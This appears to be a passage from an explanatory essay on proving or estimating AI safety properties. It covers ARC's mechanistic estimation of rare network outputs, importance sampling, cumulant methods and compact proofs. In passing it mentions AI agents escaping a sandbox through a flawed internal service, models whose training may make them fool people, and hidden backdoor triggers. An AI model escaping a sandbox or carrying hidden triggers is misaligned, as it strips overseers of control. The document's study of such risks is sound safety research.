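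The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its early results in physical settings are modest. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and started work with companies. ARIA doesn't report any physical system in regular use under a proven guarantee. The demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for is now further off, at least outside software. But ARIA's change of course doesn't show that Dickson was right, because it wasn't prompted by a finding that such guarantees are impossible.

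The new direction may still matter for AI safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of their sandbox through flaws in an internal service. A proof that the service couldn't pass messages between agents or connect them to the internet would have been about software, and people could have written the specification in a few lines.

### Which properties are left to prove?

The best candidates for proof are limits on what a machine will accept or pass on, because engineers design the whole mechanism that enforces them and can keep it simple. Even proofs about these limits depend on some facts that only observation can establish.

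| Property | Can a proof cover it? | What people must establish by observation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody logs in without valid credentials | Yes, for every input | The hardware works as modelled, and nobody has stolen a password |
| A DNA machine makes only sequences on a list | Yes, for every order | The sequences are harmless, alone and in combination |
| An AI chip stops when its licence runs out | Yes, for the chip's design | Nobody can tamper with the chip or its clock |
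| An AI chip works only in one country | Only the chip's response to a position signal | The signal is genuine |
| A cable never carries too much | Only while demand stays in the modelled range | Real demand stays in that range |
| A chatbot never misleads anyone | No, for want of an accepted formal definition | Nearly everything |

Limiting the AI's interface can also make an empirical model easier to write. Engineers could put a simple device between the AI and the cars, and prove that it never lets through an instruction for more than 5 MW and lets nothing through if the meter reads above 90 MW. The worst case would then be 91 + 3 + 5.25 = 99.25 MW, whatever the AI proposed, so the engineers wouldn't have to verify each of its plans. Their model would still have to be right about the effect of football finals. But if the device is the AI's only connection to the outside, the model can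 leave out what the AI might do through other channels, such as e-mail.

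## Can a network's behaviour be estimated from its weights?

A device that limits an AI's instructions to a power grid works whatever the AI proposes, but the engineers would still like to know how often the AI will propose something dangerous. If dangerous proposals are rare enough, sampling won't reveal them, and no tool can verify a large language model for every input. The table of rules for machine 118050142 gave its error rate without sampling, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, wants to do something similar for neural networks. Its goal is an algorithm that calculates from a network's weights how often the network will behave in a certain way. The result would be an estimate, less certain than a proof.

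### Independent until shown otherwise

ARC relies on heuristic arguments, which fill gaps in knowledge with default assumptions, mainly that two quantities are independent unless something in the system's structure connects them. Anyone who finds such a connection can revise the estimate, whereas no later discovery can overturn a valid proof.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example of a circuit that receives three random bits. It outputs 1 if the first and second bits are both 1 and the second and third bits are both 1. Each of these two conditions holds a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, the circuit would output 1 in 1/16 of cases. But the conditions share the second bit, so only three bits need to be 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. Reading the circuit is enough to correct the estimate.

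The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure in this way and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour people have seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, explains how this differs from sampling with the example of estimating what share of the roughly one billion numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the share is half and that checking one number gives no information about another. It counts the 520 successes only for the numbers we checked, so the estimate becomes 50.000002%. The mechanistic estimate is better here, because mathematicians have proved that the share is close to half.

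Under this rule, suppose a heuristic argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs. Most people would expect another 1, but the mechanistic estimate would stay very close to 0 until someone explained the hundred ones. ARC accepts this because it believes that a short explanation exists whenever a network always outputs 1. It is strict because training has shaped the weights to produce behaviour that looks good to people, and possibly to fool them, so a good record may be misleading. ARC does not object to sampling the inputs, because nobody can deduce, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, and those requests have not been optimised to deceive anyone.

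### When three things must go wrong

Suppose a program checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. By studying the model, researchers establish that the conditions are independent and that each holds for one input in a million. In this example from ARC, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Waiting for a catastrophe to occur would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or 2.7 million years at a billion requests a day. Roughly estimating each condition's probability takes only a few million runs, and ARC hopes to reduce that number by analysing the structure behind each condition.

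If the conditions aren't independent, the estimate may be badly wrong. If the first condition always brings about the other two, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A much weaker connection can also make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three conditions hold at once. Each condition still holds for about one input in a million, so the separate estimates hardly change. But the probability of a catastrophe is now one in a billion, a billion times the estimate.

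Three million runs would have only a 0.3% chance of including that trigger. Sampling on this scale can't show that the conditions are independent, so researchers have to establish independence by understanding the model. If they find the part of the network that responds to the trigger, they can raise the estimate to 10⁻⁹.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC chose sampling as the standard for judging its methods. Averaging the results of *N* random runs gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of a single run divided by *N*. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the variance is 1/4, so 10,000 runs give a mean squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point.

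The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. In ARC's main version, the input has two parts, a context *c* and a random part *x*. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all *x* for a given *c*. According to the principle,

- for every architecture, there is a mechanistic estimator,
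- and for every setting of the weights, there is some advice about the network's structure, no longer than the list of weights up to a constant factor,
- such that for every *N*, the estimator takes no longer than *N* runs of the network, again up to a constant factor,
- and its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no greater than the average variance divided by *N*.

If *G*(*c*) is the estimate and *M*(*c*, *x*) is the network's output, the last condition is

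E_*c*[(*G*(*c*) − E_*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ E_*c*[Var_*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)]] / *N*,

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The principle therefore covers the worst possible weights, but only the average context. Without contexts, the advice could simply state the answer. With 100-bit contexts there are about 10³⁰ answers, far too many to list.

This is still not a complete mathematical statement, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The principle also requires only that good advice exist. A more practical version requires a second algorithm to find the advice during training, in about the time training takes. The error is then also averaged over the randomness in training.

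ARC's main argument for the principle is that large departures from a sensible default don't happen by chance. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits and a heuristic argument gives a 50% chance that it outputs 1, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 runs would reveal the difference. With so many possible inputs, a gap that large can't be an accident, so something in the circuit must explain it. Two parts of the circuit might use the same bits, as in the three-bit example, or the output might depend only on the first ten bits and be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Once the advice identifies those ten bits, the estimator can check every combination with about a tenth as many runs as sampling needs.

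Some networks may have almost no structure to exploit, so ARC claims only that an estimator can match sampling in general. It expects an estimator that always matches sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The plan depends on that improvement, because matching sampling isn't hard for rare events. If a behaviour occurs once in a billion inputs, estimating its probability from a million runs gives a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. Always guessing 0 is useless, yet its squared error is 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller.

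Another reason to doubt the conjecture is that it implies one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and their strategies. Finding the advice may also be impossible in practice. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network, reading its weights would reveal no more than testing it. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A customer who gets only the finished weights from a dishonest supplier couldn't do that.

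The same account says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls its research programme "an ambitious bet".

### Rare words in small transformers

ARC's first experiments on rare outputs, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used trained transformers with one, two and four layers. The aim was to estimate how often each model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next, given random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code.

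Wu and Hilton first ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. They tested their methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of 0.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely and then corrects for having oversampled them. If the search picks an input 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, each success with that input counts as one thousandth of a success.

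Another approach can estimate the probability without finding any such input. It records the model's internal activity just before the last step on 65,000 inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these that would lead the model to output the token. The method works only if the two parts are independent.

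Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the averages:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| A bell curve fitted to the gap between the token and the model's top choice | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
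| Recombined internal activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling that treats each position in the input separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling that considers the whole input | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best methods gave only rough estimates. The scores also include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

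More runs improved the recombination method, but it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the method's assumption that the two parts are independent. The method only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, if *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *X* and *X*² are uncorrelated, although *X*² depends entirely on *X*. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

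Their own method approaches a rare event in stages, so a one-in-a-million chance might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each stage it keeps the records of internal activity that are closest to producing the token, then varies them to make new ones. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. Recombination could still do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

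Importance sampling may have performed best in these tests, but it fails if nobody can find an input that produces the behaviour, as in Hilton's example of a model with a scrambled trigger. One can still estimate how often that trigger occurs by treating the scrambling function's output as random.

### Calculating instead of running

ARC then turned to networks with random weights, as all networks have before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs.

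A single ReLU shows how a calculation can replace runs. If its input follows the standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging ten thousand random runs would estimate this figure with a typical error of about 0.006. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up hundreds of such outputs, and the total again roughly follows a bell curve. One can therefore calculate its mean and variance from the weights and repeat the process for the next layer.

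The totals don't follow a bell curve exactly, and units in the same layer are correlated because they share inputs. Wu and colleagues correct for this by tracking quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher orders are 0 for a bell curve, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from one. Tracking more orders takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

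They proved that for networks of a fixed depth, their best algorithm can reach the same accuracy as sampling with less computation, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The result applies only when the target error is small enough, and the proof assumes simple functions that are polynomials, which ReLU isn't. Their experiments did use ReLU. They compared the algorithm with sampling on networks 256 units wide, using the same number of arithmetic operations:

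| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its algorithms often took more wall-clock time than sampling because it hadn't seriously optimised them for the hardware.

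The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing 0 for events with a probability below one in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. It remained more accurate than all the alternatives they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695, or about one in 57 million.

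ARC has also studied the problem of finding the average product of many random factors. Suppose we draw two lines through the centre of a circle and choose one side of each. For each line, a random point on the circle lies on the chosen side half the time, so if these events were independent, the point would lie on both chosen sides a quarter of the time. If the two sides face directions 60 degrees apart, they overlap in 120 of the circle's 360 degrees, so the true figure is a third. With many such conditions in many dimensions, the probability of meeting them all is also the probability that every ReLU in a one-layer random network is switched on.

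The Alignment Research Center's method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that, ignoring logarithmic terms, the method roughly matches or beats sampling on the problem about sides and on counting the solutions of random logic puzzles. It did worse on the permanent, a sum of products of entries from a table of random zeros and ones.

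### Random networks and trained ones

The network with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, so a language model with a trillion weights is about 3 million times as large. Training is a bigger problem than size, because the calculation relies on random weights rarely producing strong connections among many units. Training can create such connections, and a behaviour may depend on one that the algorithm has dropped to save computation. ARC would need advice that identifies the important connections and changes with each step of training.

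Even small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights that nobody has yet fully explained. ARC has reported partial progress on networks that have one very wide hidden layer and only their final weights trained.

Even random networks are hard to estimate when they are deep. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* introduces a contest to estimate their average activity. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says that ARC's methods break down as depth grows. Entries may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, as one entrant explains in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*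 (skibidi toilet, 2026).

Another entrant, skye_nygaard (2026), reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 networks in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. The score reflects both accuracy and computation. This entry still ran the networks, but on a fixed set of well-spread inputs instead of random ones. So at this depth, an entry could score well while still running the network.

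If ARC's approach worked for trained models, developers could adjust the weights to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if no catastrophe occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tried a small version of this by training a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are only reliable for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it learns.

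### Shorter proofs from understanding

Understanding how a trained network works can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to find the largest number in a list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes about 16.8 million runs. If the network gives larger numbers more attention and then outputs a copy of the number that gets the most attention, a proof can instead check whether the larger number in each pair gets enough extra attention. There are only 4,096 pairs. The proof must also check that the network copies each number correctly.

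This saves a lot of work, but the proven limit may be lower than the true accuracy. A proof that considers pairs must allow for the worst effects the other numbers in the list could have, even if those effects never occur together. Gross and colleagues found that they could grade an explanation by how close the proven limit came to the true accuracy. If a network is right 99% of the time but the proof guarantees only 60%, the explanation has probably missed something. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing any explanation of how a network produces its output.

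The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. After they had explained the main parts of the calculation, small leftover terms remained that looked like noise. A proof must allow for all of these terms pushing the result in the worst direction. If 100 terms can each change the result by 0.01 either way, the proof must allow for a total change of 1, even though independent terms would typically add up to about 0.1. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which is close to what ARC is trying to do.

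They also couldn't much shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. Their networks contained only attention, without the MLP layers and normalisation found in ordinary transformers. The proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about how these networks work.

### Checking an interpretation

Interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, can already help people decide what to test. For example, if researchers found a part of a language model that seemed to switch off its refusals in response to a certain phrase, they could test that interpretation by giving the model the phrase. Until they did, it would be a hypothesis. Anthropic's researchers could measure how well their probe detected backdoors because they had planted the triggers themselves and could run the models with them.

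Mechanistic estimates need the same kind of check. ARC evaluates them mainly by comparing them with a model's actual accuracy. For this comparison, Wu and Hilton needed 4.3 billion runs for each kind of input, and Wu and colleagues used 17 billion. These runs were only for checking, so the estimates themselves may still take little compute. But nobody can check an estimated catastrophe probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by running the model and counting catastrophes.

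People would then have to trust the method because it had worked for more common events, or because somebody had proved a limit on its average error. The first reason requires extrapolating to rarer events, and the existing theorem on average error covers only networks with random weights. A compact proof doesn't have this problem, since anyone can check it without a sample of runs, but nobody has one for a large language model.

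For now, a high estimate of danger is more useful than a low one because it gives developers a reason to look for the mechanism and try to trigger it in a safe setting. A low estimate may mean that the model is safe, or that the calculation left out a connection between conditions, such as the one-in-a-billion trigger that makes three separate conditions hold at once.
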